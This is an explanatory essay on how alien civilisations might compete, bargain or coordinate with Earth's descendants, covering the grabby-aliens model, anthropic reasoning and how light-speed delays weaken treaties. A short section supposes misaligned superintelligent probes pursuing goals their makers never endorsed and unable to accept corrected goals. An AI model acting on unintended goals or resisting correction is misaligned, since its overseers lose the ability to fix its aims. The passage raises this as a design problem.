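# Cooperation and Conflict with Alien Civilisations in the Long-Term Future

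## Why other civilisations matter to plans for the far future

If people from Earth, or the machines they build, spread beyond the solar system, they might meet a civilisation that began somewhere else. The two might fight over stars, divide them by agreement, or adjust to each other without ever exchanging a message. The likelihood of each outcome affects how much a spacefaring future would be worth and what goals people should give to the AI systems that would probably carry out the expansion.

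Nobody has detected an alien civilisation, so the subject rests on physics, which limits who could reach whom, on game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose) and on ethics. Observation helps only a little. Universe Today's *We've Been Listening for Ten Years. Here's What We Heard* reports that a team at the University of California, Los Angeles spent ten years recording radio emissions from more than 70,000 stars and planetary systems. Its software flagged 100 million candidate signals, all of which came from human technology. The team concludes, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 16,000 stars within 20,000 light years has a transmitter strong enough for the search to detect. Mogensen (2026), *Search for alien technology on interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS comes up empty*, reports that astronomers also checked that comet for signs of technology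 and found none.

The radio result covers only certain kinds of radio signal from part of one galaxy. Civilisations could exist around far fewer than one star in 16,000 and still matter to arguments about the far future. The lack of detected signals also does not show that the galaxy is empty. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, a review of the traces that alien technology might leave, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) reject that inference because people have barely searched systematically for probes or signs of past visits.

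### What there is to reach

The number of stars that can be reached from Earth has a physical limit. The space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and on the standard model of cosmology the expansion is accelerating. As a result, nothing that leaves Earth now, even light, can ever reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Ord (2021) puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years, measured to where the galaxies are now, and calls the sphere within it the affectable universe. It contains between 10^21 and 10^23 stars in about 20 billion galaxies, which are less than 5% of the galaxies visible from Earth in principle.

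Real ships would be slower than light. A ship that maintains a fraction *f* of light speed gets only *f* times as far as light, so it can reach *f*³ of the volume. At a tenth of light speed, that is a thousandth of the affectable universe, or some 20 million galaxies. Below roughly 0.2% of light speed, a civilisation might never leave the Milky Way. Even then, most of the resources open to Earth's descendants would lie outside the solar system, since one galaxy holds around 100 billion stars. This assumes that someone could use those resources. Ord points out that dark matter and very thin gas between galaxies make up 98% of all matter, and nobody knows how to use either.

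The outer limit on how far ships could travel also depends on dark energy, the unknown form of energy behind the accelerating expansion, having a constant density, as it does in the standard model. Ord writes that current measurements agree with this but can't yet exclude the alternatives. If dark energy behaved differently enough for the acceleration to stop, ships could keep reaching more distant galaxies without limit. In a large enough universe, an expanding civilisation would then eventually meet others, however small the chance of life on any one planet, as long as that chance isn't zero.

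### Who else might claim it

Only some aliens would compete for any of this. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) sorts civilisations into two kinds. "Loud" civilisations expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they hold. The paper models a simplified version of these, called "grabby". "Quiet" civilisations stay near home, die out early or leave no visible mark. An "expanding civilisation" is any that keeps enlarging the region of space it controls.

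An expanding civilisation matters to Earth's descendants if it can reach any place that they could also reach, even if it can't reach Earth. Ord calculates that a civilisation setting out today could do this from up to 33 billion light years away, which is twice the radius of the affectable universe. A region of that radius has eight times the volume of the affectable universe and, at the density of galaxies Ord uses, contains about 160 billion galaxies where such a civilisation could start. One that set out earlier could come from even further away.

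For most of his paper, Ord sets aliens aside and finds that little is lost by waiting. The affectable universe loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year, so a delay of 50 million years would lose 1%. He concludes that even a tiny gain in safety would justify going slowly. Delay loses somewhat more if there are other civilisations, since they may take whatever Earth's descendants leave alone. But Hanson and colleagues estimate that a first meeting is some 200 million to 2 billion years away, and on that timescale a century spent being careful would still lose very little. Aliens therefore give little reason to hurry. Any reason they give to plan now has to come from the amount at stake when two such civilisations meet, and from the chance that people will settle some of the important choices long before then.

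### Probes that build more probes

The usual proposal for taking over millions of galaxies is to use self-replicating probes. Each probe mines material at a star and builds copies of itself, which leave for other stars and do the same, so one launch can settle many systems. The idea goes back at least to work by the mathematician John von Neumann, published posthumously in 1966. If the number of probes doubles with each round of copying, a single probe becomes more than 100 billion after 37 rounds, about one for every star in a large galaxy.

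Travel then becomes the slowest step, but it still takes little time compared with the galaxy's age of about 13 billion years. A probe moving at a tenth of light speed would cross the Milky Way in about a million years. Vidal and colleagues calculate that a civilisation that had travelled at that speed for as long as Earth has existed could have made the crossing 4,500 times. Exploring the whole disc would take longer, and the estimates they cite range from 50 million to one billion years.

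The astronomer Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, extends this reasoning from one galaxy to the whole universe with a deliberately bare model. Every galaxy has the same small, constant chance per unit of time of producing a launch. Each launch becomes a sphere that grows at a fixed speed *u* and permanently transforms every galaxy it passes. The fraction of galaxies transformed by a given date is

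*F* = 1 − exp(−(*X*_self + *X*_wave))

where *X*_self is the expected number of launches from within a galaxy, and *X*_wave is the expected number of spheres from elsewhere that have had time to reach it. The second term grows with *u*³, for the same reason that a faster ship has more volume open to it.

Very few probe launches would be enough to fill much of the universe. Suppose launches could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and probes travel at a tenth of light speed. Half the universe would then be full today if about one galaxy in a million, or one star in 10^17, had ever produced a launch. For probes close to light speed, the figure falls to one galaxy in a billion. This calculation gives no evidence about how many launches there have been, and its premises could reasonably be doubted, especially that a wave of probes never stalls and that nobody stops it. Still, because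 so few launches are needed, the character of the average alien hardly matters. Even if nearly all of them were content to stay at home, a single exception among a vast number of stars would fill a large region.

In the best-known protest, Carl Sagan and William Newman warned in 1983 that self-replicating machines without constraints could spread through the galaxy like a dangerous infection, and argued that advanced civilisations might therefore refuse to build them. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts this as an important objection but replies that expansion doesn't require unconstrained replication. That seems right, though a civilisation would then have to trust its constraints to hold through an enormous number of copies. Another problem is that refusal explains an empty sky only if almost every civilisation refuses. Some writers call such explanations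 the "monocultural fallacy" because they require unrelated species to behave alike.

### Why AI comes into it

Galaxies typically lie millions of light years apart, so a craft must last for millions of years and still be able to slow down and start an outpost at the end. Ord thinks such a journey would be particularly hard for flesh-and-blood humans. Biological settlers also need suitable worlds, and the scarcity of those worlds leaves big gaps in some models of settlement. Kipping notes that this scarcity should matter less for a probe that only needs raw material.

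A probe that far from home can't ask for instructions, since the question and the answer would each take millions of years to arrive. Its software has to decide on the spot whether to trade with a stranger, attack or leave. AI systems would therefore do the negotiating and fighting on at least one side of a frontier between civilisations, and probably on both. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) go further in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, arguing that any alien intelligence within reach is most likely AI. They assume that AI beyond human level is possible and that every civilisation that doesn't destroy itself eventually builds it. Both assumptions are plausible, but there is no evidence from a second planet to support them.

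A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject. A superintelligence could be misaligned, and Turchin and Denkenberger point out that an AI which had destroyed its own civilisation could still send out probes. If something from Earth ever meets something from an alien civilisation, either one might therefore have goals that the civilisation it came from never endorsed.

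Early choices could therefore have large effects later. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2006) argued that a superintelligence may become unstoppably powerful, and that its designers choose its original motivations. If he is right, the designers may get only one chance to choose well. Distance makes corrections even harder. If engineers find a flaw in a probe's goals a century after launching it at 99% of light speed, their radio message will need another 9,900 years to catch up, unless the probe stops on the way. The message will help only if they left the probe able to accept new goals.

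Even so, the first set of goals might not last. Ord warns that over billions of years, a civilisation's values could drift so far that its original aims fail. Copying the goals exactly and refusing all changes might prevent this, but it would also preserve any mistakes in them. The early goals may therefore still change by accident, even if they are hard to change deliberately.

No one knows how soon the expansion could begin. Kipping cites work by Alex Ellery that calls self-replicating machines "imminent", while Turchin and Denkenberger say only that some form of them could be possible within a hundred years.

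A reader commenting on the online post *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* argues that all this can wait for a superintelligence, which would by definition be better than any human at working out what aliens are like. The claim about forecasting is hard to dispute, but better forecasts wouldn't give an AI the right goals. A misaligned AI would use them to pursue the wrong ones.

### Fighting, bargaining and adjusting unseen

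Alien civilisations could affect humanity's far future through conflict. Two expanding civilisations that meet want some of the same matter, and each may fear what the other will do with a head start. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, raises the possibility that something like natural selection works on a cosmic scale and tends to extinguish species that advertise themselves. Humanity could also be the threat: if it is first, Turchin and Denkenberger observe, its expansion could kill other intelligent species or prevent them from ever arising. Conflict is mostly a concern for the very long run. Turchin and Denkenberger regard the familiar alien invasion as a minuscule risk, and the arrival of a fast wave of alien machines as unlikely in any given year, because its probability is spread over billions of years.

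The two could also bargain. War destroys some of what both sides want, so there may be ways to divide it that both prefer to fighting. *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* calls a cooperative outcome between two AIs a "values handshake", and argues that much depends on what the aliens care about. For instance, a conflict that caused great suffering would be less likely if the aliens' AI minded suffering more than Earth's did. Whether either side could believe the other's promises is a separate and harder problem.

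The last possibility is that beliefs about what aliens would want, or how they would probably react, could shape conduct on Earth even if nobody ever hears from them. Kent's paper suggests that an intelligent species might reasonably worry about advertising itself and stay discreet, whether or not dangerous neighbours exist. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, takes a more cooperative view and suggests that people may have reason to build a superintelligence that respects the norms of whatever powers already exist in the cosmos.

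An argument from what we expect aliens to prefer has less evidence behind it than claims about fighting or bargaining, because contact will never correct a wrong guess about those preferences. But fighting and bargaining cannot begin until two civilisations can reach the same place, whereas this argument, if it works, applies before the first probe leaves and could include civilisations far outside the affectable universe.

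## Whether and when expanding civilisations would meet

The estimate that a first meeting lies 200 million to 2 billion years away comes from a model with only three unknowns: how often expanding civilisations start, how fast they spread, and a power *n* that sets how steeply the number of starts rises as the universe ages. Hanson and colleagues think they can estimate each to within roughly a factor of four from the history of life on Earth, today's date and the fact that astronomers have seen no sign of such civilisations.

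The rest of the model assumes that every expanding civilisation spreads in all directions at the same speed, visibly changes the space it takes, prevents anyone like us from arising inside it, and keeps its territory unless another such civilisation takes it. The authors call the model "plausibly over-simplified".

### Hard steps

The power *n* comes from an idea that the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. Suppose that getting from lifeless matter to a technological species takes a series of steps in a fixed order. Some are "hard", meaning that on average they would take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing one hard step with average waiting time *a* in a much shorter time *T* is about *T*/*a*. If *n* such steps have to fit into the same window, the chance of completing them all is about

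*P*(*T*) ≈ *T*ⁿ / (*n*! × *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₙ)

The difficulty of the steps makes this number small, but how it grows with time depends only on how many steps there are. Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953, because a cell usually needs six or seven rare mutations before it turns cancerous.

With *n* = 6, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance of producing advanced life, and one that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Of the planets that do produce advanced life, only one in 64 does so in the first half of its habitable window, and nearly half do so in the last tenth.

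Earth is the only example from which to estimate *n*, the number of hard steps. When all the hard steps finish within the habitable window *T*, each takes about *T*/(*n* + 1) on average, however hard it was, and the time left at the end averages the same. Earth's habitable window is about 5.4 billion years long, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests roughly four hard steps. But life appeared only about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests twelve or thirteen. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a cautious middle value and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible. The evidence for these values is weak, because it consists of two intervals from one planet, and the estimates they give differ by a factor of three.

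The model then applies the same law to galaxy-sized regions, counting time from the Big Bang. At *n* = 6, the number of civilisations that have ever started in unclaimed space doubles over about the next 1.7 billion years. Most expanding civilisations therefore start fairly close together in time by cosmic standards, and the first one does not get the whole universe to itself.

### The deadline

Vidal and colleagues cite an estimate that the Sun formed after about 86% of all the stars born so far in the galaxy, so by that measure humans came late. But 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last about two thousand times longer. If planets around these longer-lived stars can support advanced life, the *T*ⁿ law implies that they are overwhelmingly more likely to produce it, and almost all civilisations should appear in the very distant future.

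Hanson and colleagues calculate that, with *n* = 6, humans are among the first 10.6% of advanced life ever to appear, even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years. If some planets stay habitable for over a trillion years, humans are in the first 1%.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" argues that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, which sets a deadline because no one can arise in empty space after that. Anyone who sees an empty universe must therefore have come early.

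The obvious alternative is that planets around small, long-lived stars are no good for life. These stars produce violent flares, and a planet close enough to stay warm may keep one face permanently towards its star. One reply is that such planets would have to be almost completely useless for advanced life, not just worse than Earth, for this explanation to work. Another is that it assumes advanced life must follow a path like ours. Ocean worlds, for example, would escape most of the usual problems.

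They also use the deadline to estimate how often expanding civilisations start, treating today's date as a random draw from the dates at which such civilisations begin. This works even if humans never expand, as long as they had some chance of doing so and live at a typical time and place for such a civilisation to begin.

### What an empty sky says about speed

On average, by the time an expanding civilisation starts, others already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume according to the paper's abstract, or a third to a half according to its main text. This seems hard to reconcile with what astronomers see, because if so much of the universe has changed its appearance, some of the change should be visible.

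Slowly expanding aliens would be visible long before they arrived. If a civilisation starts expanding a billion light years away, its light reaches Earth after a billion years, ignoring the expansion of space. If its frontier moves at a tenth of light speed, it arrives nine billion years after the light, and throughout that time a large and growing alien region is visible in Earth's sky. At nine-tenths of light speed, the gap is only about 110 million years, and few civilisations would happen to arise in so short a time. Fast aliens would already have taken most of the places from which they could be seen.

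An empty sky therefore means that any expanding civilisations are fast. The paper finds that speeds below about a third of light speed fit the evidence badly, and concludes that the true speed is more than half of light speed. Even half is hard to reconcile with an empty sky, because in the paper's scenario with that speed and *n* = 6, at least three-quarters of civilisations could already see another one when they started.

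With all three numbers in place, the model predicts when a civilisation from Earth would run into another. Hanson and colleagues give figures for two scenarios:

| | Half light speed, *n* = 6 | Three-quarters light speed, *n* = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates at which the middle half of civilisations start (billions of years after the Big Bang; today is 13.8) | 15.3 to 21.2 | 13.5 to 16.0 |
| Wait until the first meeting, middle half of cases | 490 million to 2.2 billion years | 190 to 880 million years |
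| Wait in the quickest 1% of cases | under 19 million years | under 6 million years |

The headline range of 200 million to 2 billion years covers only the middle of the distribution. Estimates of the longest waits are the least reliable, because these waits occur when humans are among the first to arise, which is where the power law fits worst. The estimates also assume that Earth's descendants expand. If they stayed at home, the aliens would have to cover the whole distance, and the wait would at least double.

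Each civilisation ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies if those that meet stop there and keep what they have. Ord counted 20 billion galaxies that something leaving Earth at light speed could reach. The two papers count galaxies somewhat differently, but on these figures Earth's descendants would get at most about one in 700 of them, and others would get nearly all the rest.

### An earlier model without the hard steps

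*On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations at cosmological distances* (Olson 2015) had already used much of this approach, modelling civilisations as spheres that start at random and grow at a constant speed. The rate at which they start follows the number of Earth-like planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old that no nearby gamma-ray burst, an intense flash of radiation, has recently sterilised. Olson set the overall rate by assuming that humans arrived at an average time or, at worst, two standard deviations late.

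Olson analysed 27 scenarios, with expansion speeds from 0.1 to 0.9 of light speed. In each, the nearest visible alien region typically covered about 1% of the whole sky, give or take a factor of ten. One per cent of the sky is about two thousand times the area of the full Moon, but the galaxies in the region would be around a billion light years away and the change in them might be subtle.

In his model, humans arrive only slightly earlier than average even if there are no expanding civilisations, because the model counts only planets of about Earth's age and so gives long-lived stars no advantage. The timing of our arrival is therefore compatible with expanding aliens but gives no particular reason to believe in them.

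In 2021 Hanson and colleagues knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that some hard steps had occurred. But Kipping reports that Mills and colleagues "forcefully challenged" the hard-steps model in 2025. If that challenge succeeds, the deadline loses most of its support, although the aliens might still exist.

### Reasoning from one's own existence

A deeper disagreement is about what our existence is evidence for. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a universe contains one inhabited planet or a million, and you find yourself on an inhabited planet. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should reason as if you were picked at random from all possible observers, which makes the universe with a million inhabited planets a million times more likely than the universe with one. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were picked at random only from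 the observers who actually exist. The odds then remain even, because both universes would contain observers on an inhabited planet.

In *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Cook (2022) finds that under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one should be almost certain that there will be many expanding civilisations in the part of the future that Earth can affect. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one should be about 85% confident that there will be none. The SSA result contradicts Hanson and colleagues, whose argument implicitly uses SSA.

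The two assumptions lead to different conclusions because SSA favours theories on which we are typical, and a deadline makes us only somewhat more typical. Suppose the universe became habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and the deadline falls at 20 billion. A planet around a long-lived star then has 15 billion years to produce a civilisation, about three times as long as Earth has. With *n* = 6, it is about 729 times more likely than Earth to produce one, so we would still be atypical in living around a star like the Sun. Under SSA, a better explanation is that planets around long-lived stars are barren, which would make us typical even if there were no aliens.

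Cook also built a toy model to test how strong the deadline effect is. He compared a setting in which about 5,200 expanding civilisations exist by 20 billion years after the Big Bang, enough to create a deadline, with one in which the expected number is only 0.4. The setting without a deadline fits our situation ten thousand times better.

Cook also thinks Hanson and colleagues make a mistake by combining two assumptions. They estimate *n* partly from how much habitable time Earth has left, which treats us as typical of civilisations on planets with habitable windows like Earth's, and they then treat us as typical of all civilisations everywhere. In a reply to Hanson, Cook accepts that there are other reasons to expect many hard steps, such as the apparent difficulty of particular stages in evolution, and says his own starting assumptions were naive about this.

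His SSA result is fragile, though, because SSA also favours expanding aliens if one is certain that planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. Astronomers might eventually find out whether dim red stars have planets with life. The answer matters a great deal to someone who accepts SSA, but much less to someone who accepts SIA, who expects expanding aliens even without the argument from earliness.

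Cook describes a universe of the kind that is likely under SIA, in which five hard steps would take 75 billion years each on average. About 7,000 expanding civilisations arise in every volume the size of the observable universe, and they already occupy 22% of space. Even so, the typical wait before anyone on Earth could see one is about 1.5 billion years, and the chance that their light arrives in the next century is about one in 20 million. A civilisation from Earth would get about 0.1% of the region open to it.

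Cook prefers to ask in which possible worlds a person's choices would matter most, and to act as if we live in one of those worlds. On this approach, total utilitarians, who want to maximise the sum of welfare, should act as if many expanding civilisations are coming, while average utilitarians, who care about welfare per person, should mostly act as if none are. In the world a total utilitarian would bet on, only about 150 such civilisations arise per observable universe, and Earth's descendants wait about 20 billion years before they can see another.

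There is no generally accepted way to choose between these rules, so the same astronomical evidence can lead to near certainty that aliens will be there or to a fairly confident belief that they won't, depending on the rule. The range from Hanson and colleagues is best read as an estimate of when we would meet aliens if they exist.

### Whether anyone could cross between galaxies

All of these models require craft that can travel between galaxies at a large fraction of light speed. The best-known argument that this is possible is "Eternity in Six Hours", a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. According to the summary in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, by Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, a civilisation past a certain level of technology could use the resources of a single solar system to send craft to practically every solar system in a sizeable part of the visible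 universe. The journeys would last for eons, but each launching system would have to contribute only a little, and only briefly. Civilisations that launched earlier could reach more galaxies, because the expansion of space keeps carrying galaxies out of range.

Sending a small probe to another star would take a fairly modest amount of energy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* considers a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of light speed. Its kinetic energy is about 4.5 × 10^13 joules, which is what sunlight delivers to one square kilometre of space near Earth in about nine hours. At half light speed, the same probe would have about 3,000 times as much, still a little less than all the sunlight that reaches Earth in one second. Slowing down at the destination would take more energy. It would be harder to make such a small probe survive for millions of years and then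 build an industry from whatever it finds, and no one has come close to demonstrating that.

The expansion of space also gradually slows a craft coasting between galaxies, relative to the galaxies around it. In Hanson and colleagues' model, the frontier avoids this by advancing in hops. Settlers stop, build up local resources and launch again, so the frontier keeps a steady speed relative to nearby matter. They compare it to an aeroplane, whose speed through the air depends on its engines, not on how fast it left the runway.

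If expansion is this feasible, its apparent failure to reach us needs explaining. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 argued that if anyone in the galaxy had ever launched self-replicating probes, the probes would be here by now. Given their apparent absence, Hart and Tipler concluded that no one had launched any. Tipler thought that most of the universe should be full of probes too, but he never calculated how much the expansion of space would limit their spread.

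Kipping's figure of one galaxy in a million, for probes travelling at a tenth of light speed, already accounts for the expansion, so the expansion doesn't remove the problem. He also makes a more cautious estimate, in which launches begin 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang instead of 4.5 billion. Astronomers know of rocky planets that had formed by the time the universe was 2.8 billion years old, and launches could begin at 7.3 billion years if evolution always takes at least the 4.5 billion years it took on Earth. One galaxy in 240,000 would then be enough. His model doesn't depend on hard steps, so the dispute over them doesn't affect it.

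We could be living in the unfilled half of a half-full universe, but that would require the launch rate to fall within a narrow band. In Kipping's formula, ten times as many launches take the universe from half full to 99.9% full.

How full we should expect the universe to be again depends on the choice between SSA and SIA. An infinite universe always has some gaps, and people like us could only live in a gap, so under SSA our existence is little evidence of how full the rest is. SIA most favours the universe with the most civilisations like ours. Their number is proportional to λ × exp(−*k*λ), where λ is the launch rate and *k* collects the fixed quantities in the model. More launches go with more civilisations, but they also leave less empty space for new ones, so the number peaks when about 63% of the universe is full. Kipping offers this only as a rough guide, since it assumes that civilisations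 like ours and launches become more common together.

### Other ways to explain the silence

The simplest alternative is that we are alone. Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord made this case in 2018 by accounting for how little anyone knows about the origin of life. Suppose the chance that a given star produces a civilisation is equally likely to be one in 10^10 or one in 10^40. On average, 10^22 stars would then produce 500 billion civilisations, yet there would be an even chance that they produce none. Using the range of published scientific opinion, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord estimated about a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

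If there are no other civilisations, the lack of any sign of them needs no special explanation, and nobody from Earth will ever meet one. The argument removes the presumption that aliens must exist, but it's still quite possible that they do.

Civilisations might instead be common but stay small. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum proposed that fast growth could ruin most of them. Settlement could also stop spreading. In Geoffrey Landis's model, ships have a limited range and some colonies never send out ships of their own, so large regions stay empty.

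Hanson and colleagues work out what this would imply if expanding civilisations grow out of small ones. With *n* = 6, to expect even one other civilisation in the whole past of our galaxy, one must believe that fewer than one in 10,000 small civilisations ever expands. To expect one that is active now, one must believe that fewer than one in 10 million does, even if small civilisations last a million years. In a Twitter poll that one of the team ran about humanity's own chances of expanding, the median answer was about 40%. Anyone who thinks humanity's chances are that high should expect no other civilisations in our galaxy. The calculation assumes that expanding civilisations exist at the density the model gives. If something stops every civilisation from expanding, the galaxy could be full of small ones, and no expanding civilisation would ever reach us.

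*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that such restraint is unlikely to be universal. A civilisation should send out backups of itself whenever *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of a catastrophe at home, *V* is the value it places on survival and *c* is the cost of the probes. Since the probes are cheap, almost any concern for survival is enough to justify sending them. But the inequality leaves out the harm a distant colony might do later, for instance by becoming a rival.

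The same paper proposes that civilisations do expand but are hard to detect. A civilisation could send one small probe to each of the 10,000 or so star systems within 100 light years, at a rate of one a year. If each probe built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years. None would need to enclose a star or give off much heat. Civilisations might keep quiet for fear of attack, but saving resources would be reason enough. A search for galaxies that turn much of their starlight into waste heat found no clear cases, which is evidence against civilisations that use energy on that scale but hardly any evidence against quiet ones.

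Quiet expansion would undo the argument that civilisations expand fast, since an empty-looking sky would no longer rule out slow ones. It would change the estimated date of a meeting less, because the wait doesn't depend on speed in the model from Hanson and colleagues. If civilisations spread half as fast, fitting the model to today's date puts them half as far apart, and each ends up with an eighth as many galaxies. Astronomers might then find faint circular borders in the sky. All this assumes that we would notice if we were inside someone's territory. We might not if a few inert probes in the asteroid belt count as territory.

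The last rival hypothesis is that the aliens are dormant. Sandberg and colleagues call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals lie dormant through a hot summer. Erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, so a colder universe allows more computation for the same energy. Space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum of about 3 × 10^-30 degrees, and each joule will then allow about 10^30 times as much computation. The energy in the Earth's mass could then power more computation than the energy in the entire observable universe could today. A civilisation that cares mainly about computation might therefore expand early, secure its materials and wait for the universe to cool before using them.

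The aestivation hypothesis requires that some civilisations matured long before ours, stayed coordinated, held their territory against others and left almost no visible trace. The early start is the easiest condition to meet, since a lead of only a billion years would be enough to dominate the local supercluster of galaxies. But a dormant civilisation should want to stop processes that waste the resources it is saving, and the hypothesis's proponents accept that we should see signs of this. Stars still radiate into empty space, although fusion uses up less than 1% of their mass, so a civilisation might not bother to stop it. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* notes that critics have also challenged the hypothesis on thermodynamic grounds and for ignoring what a civilisation gives up by waiting.

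If it were true, though, the first meeting might not be hundreds of millions of years away. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the owners would have to limit the technology of any young civilisation inside their territory, or bring that civilisation into their own system. People might then meet the owners soon after trying to leave home.

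## What distance does to messages, verification and enforcement

No message between two civilisations can travel faster than light. This limit hardly matters on Earth. Anders Sandberg points out in *Where are the aliens?*, an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2018), that all humans are currently within a seventh of a second of each other. People who sign a treaty can expect to ask questions, check the answers and react before much has changed, but civilisations around different stars could not.

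### One agreement, step by step

Suppose two civilisations live 100 light years apart, and one proposes that neither build weapons that can reach the other. The offer takes 100 years to arrive, and the reply takes another 100. If the sender later asks for records to prove that its neighbour is keeping the deal, it waits 200 years for them. If the neighbour cheats, light from the breach takes 100 years to reach the sender. A beam weapon fired the day that light arrives takes another 100 years to reach the neighbour, and ships travelling at half the speed of light take 200.

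A civilisation with a radius of 250 million light years would hold about 70,000 galaxies at the density Ord uses, slightly fewer than the smallest territories in the model from Hanson and colleagues. Suppose a stranger arrives at the border and offers the same deal, and the outpost there has to consult its centre. The reply would arrive 500 million years after the question was sent, ignoring the expansion of space, which would add a few per cent. In the table, the stranger stays at the border and the breach happens at the centre.

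| Step | Neighbours 100 light years apart | Border and centre 250 million light years apart |
|---|---|---|
| Offer and reply | 200 years | 500 million years |
| Request for records and answer | 200 years | 500 million years |
| From breach to detection | 100 years | 250 million years |
| From breach to punishment by a beam at light speed | 200 years | 500 million years |
| From breach to punishment by ships at half light speed | 300 years | 750 million years |

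If the stranger is the one who cheats, the outpost may notice at once. But if it needs permission to respond, it still has to wait 500 million years.

### Why repetition stops helping

People who deal with each other often have a reason to be honest, since a cheat loses future business. Game theorists describe this with a simple condition. Say that each side gains *R* a year while both keep the deal and *P* a year once it has collapsed, and that a cheat gains a larger amount, *T*, for the *D* years until punishment arrives. If both sides discount the future at a rate *r* per year, honesty pays only when

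*e*^(−*rD*) ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With the common textbook payoffs of *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is one half. If punishment takes 200 years, honesty is the better strategy as long as the discount rate is below about 0.35% a year. If it takes 500 million years, the rate must be below about one part in 700 million a year.

This rate includes both impatience and the chance that the relationship ends for another reason, such as one side collapsing or changing its goals. Even a perfectly patient civilisation would therefore need at least an even chance that the relationship lasts 500 million years. Without such stability, each dealing is close to a one-off, and a promise gives little assurance unless the side making it can bind itself in a way the other trusts. Machines that barely age might be stable enough, but no known institution has lasted even a ten-thousandth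 of that time.

The punishment may also be too weak when it arrives. A cheating civilisation that grows 1% stronger each year is about seven times as strong after 200 years and about 20 times as strong after 300.

Trade has similar problems. In *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, Sandberg expects distant civilisations to exchange information or services, because shipping raw materials would cost more than they are worth. He adds that deals are harder when both sides can't act at the same moment. If one civilisation sends a valuable design to a neighbour 100 light years away, it must wait 200 years to learn whether the neighbour will send anything in return. If both send their part on an agreed date, each has to decide without seeing what the other does. Strangers on Earth can reduce the risk by splitting a deal into small instalments, but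 at this distance 1,000 instalments, each sent only after the return for the last one arrives, would take 200,000 years.

A civilisation could make the wait feel shorter. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, imagine an entire civilisation living on ships that travel so close to light speed that their clocks run 10,000 times slower than those elsewhere in the galaxy. Crossing the Milky Way, about 87,000 light years, would then take less than nine years on board, and because everyone's clocks would slow together, travellers would not return to find everyone long dead. They calculate that a civilisation with the power output of one star could manage this. However, 10,000 years would pass outside for every year on board, which is long enough for a farming society to develop spaceflight. Reiss and Feng accept that rivals could arise in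 the meantime, and that ships at such speeds are easy to destroy. An AI could get much the same effect by running slowly, but it would have the same problem with rivals, and neither method would reduce the number of years a cheat has to profit.

### What a neighbour can check

An observer at the border of the larger territory would see the centre as it was 250 million years ago. Much of what happens there would be invisible even without the delay. A distant observer could tell that a star had been enclosed, but not that someone had designed a weapon or altered an AI's goals. Two civilisations that share a border could check each other's ships and bases near it, but a treaty that depended on inspection could probably cover only that area.

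Resident inspectors could see what happens deeper inside. But their reports would reach home no sooner than the light from a breach, so they would need the means to punish a breach themselves. Their hosts might also capture or reprogram them. A civilisation that accepts armed inspectors beside its most valuable systems gives up some control over those systems. It might do that for a much stronger neighbour, but it is hard to see why it would for an equal.

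To act in time, a civilisation has to either set its policy before its ships leave or let local agents decide. It could order every ship never to fire first and to accept any border within a certain range. Another civilisation can learn these rules and predict what the ships will do, but the ships will eventually face a situation that no one foresaw. A local agent can deal with surprises, but its centre has to trust its judgement. The other civilisation has to trust it too, because the centre could disown the agent's deal and the news would take hundreds of millions of years to arrive.

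Sandberg suggests in the interview with Wiblin that humans might want to settle some things that should hold for all their descendants before they eventually become too dispersed to coordinate.

### Controlled and influenced regions

The controlled region of a civilisation is the volume in which it can reliably enforce outcomes. Its size depends on how quickly trouble becomes irreversible. Suppose the centre has to see the trouble and then send ships at speed *v*, and that after a time *τ* it is too late to intervene. The centre can then control only what lies within a distance

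*R* = *τ* / (1/*c* + 1/*v*)

where *c* is the speed of light. If a rebellious settlement needs 300 years to build a fleet that no one could stop, and the centre's ships travel at half light speed, the controlled region has a radius of 100 light years. If the settlement needs only 30 years, the radius is 10 light years, which around the Sun would take in only about ten star systems. Loyal agents stationed everywhere would remove this limit, and the region could then grow as large as the civilisation itself.

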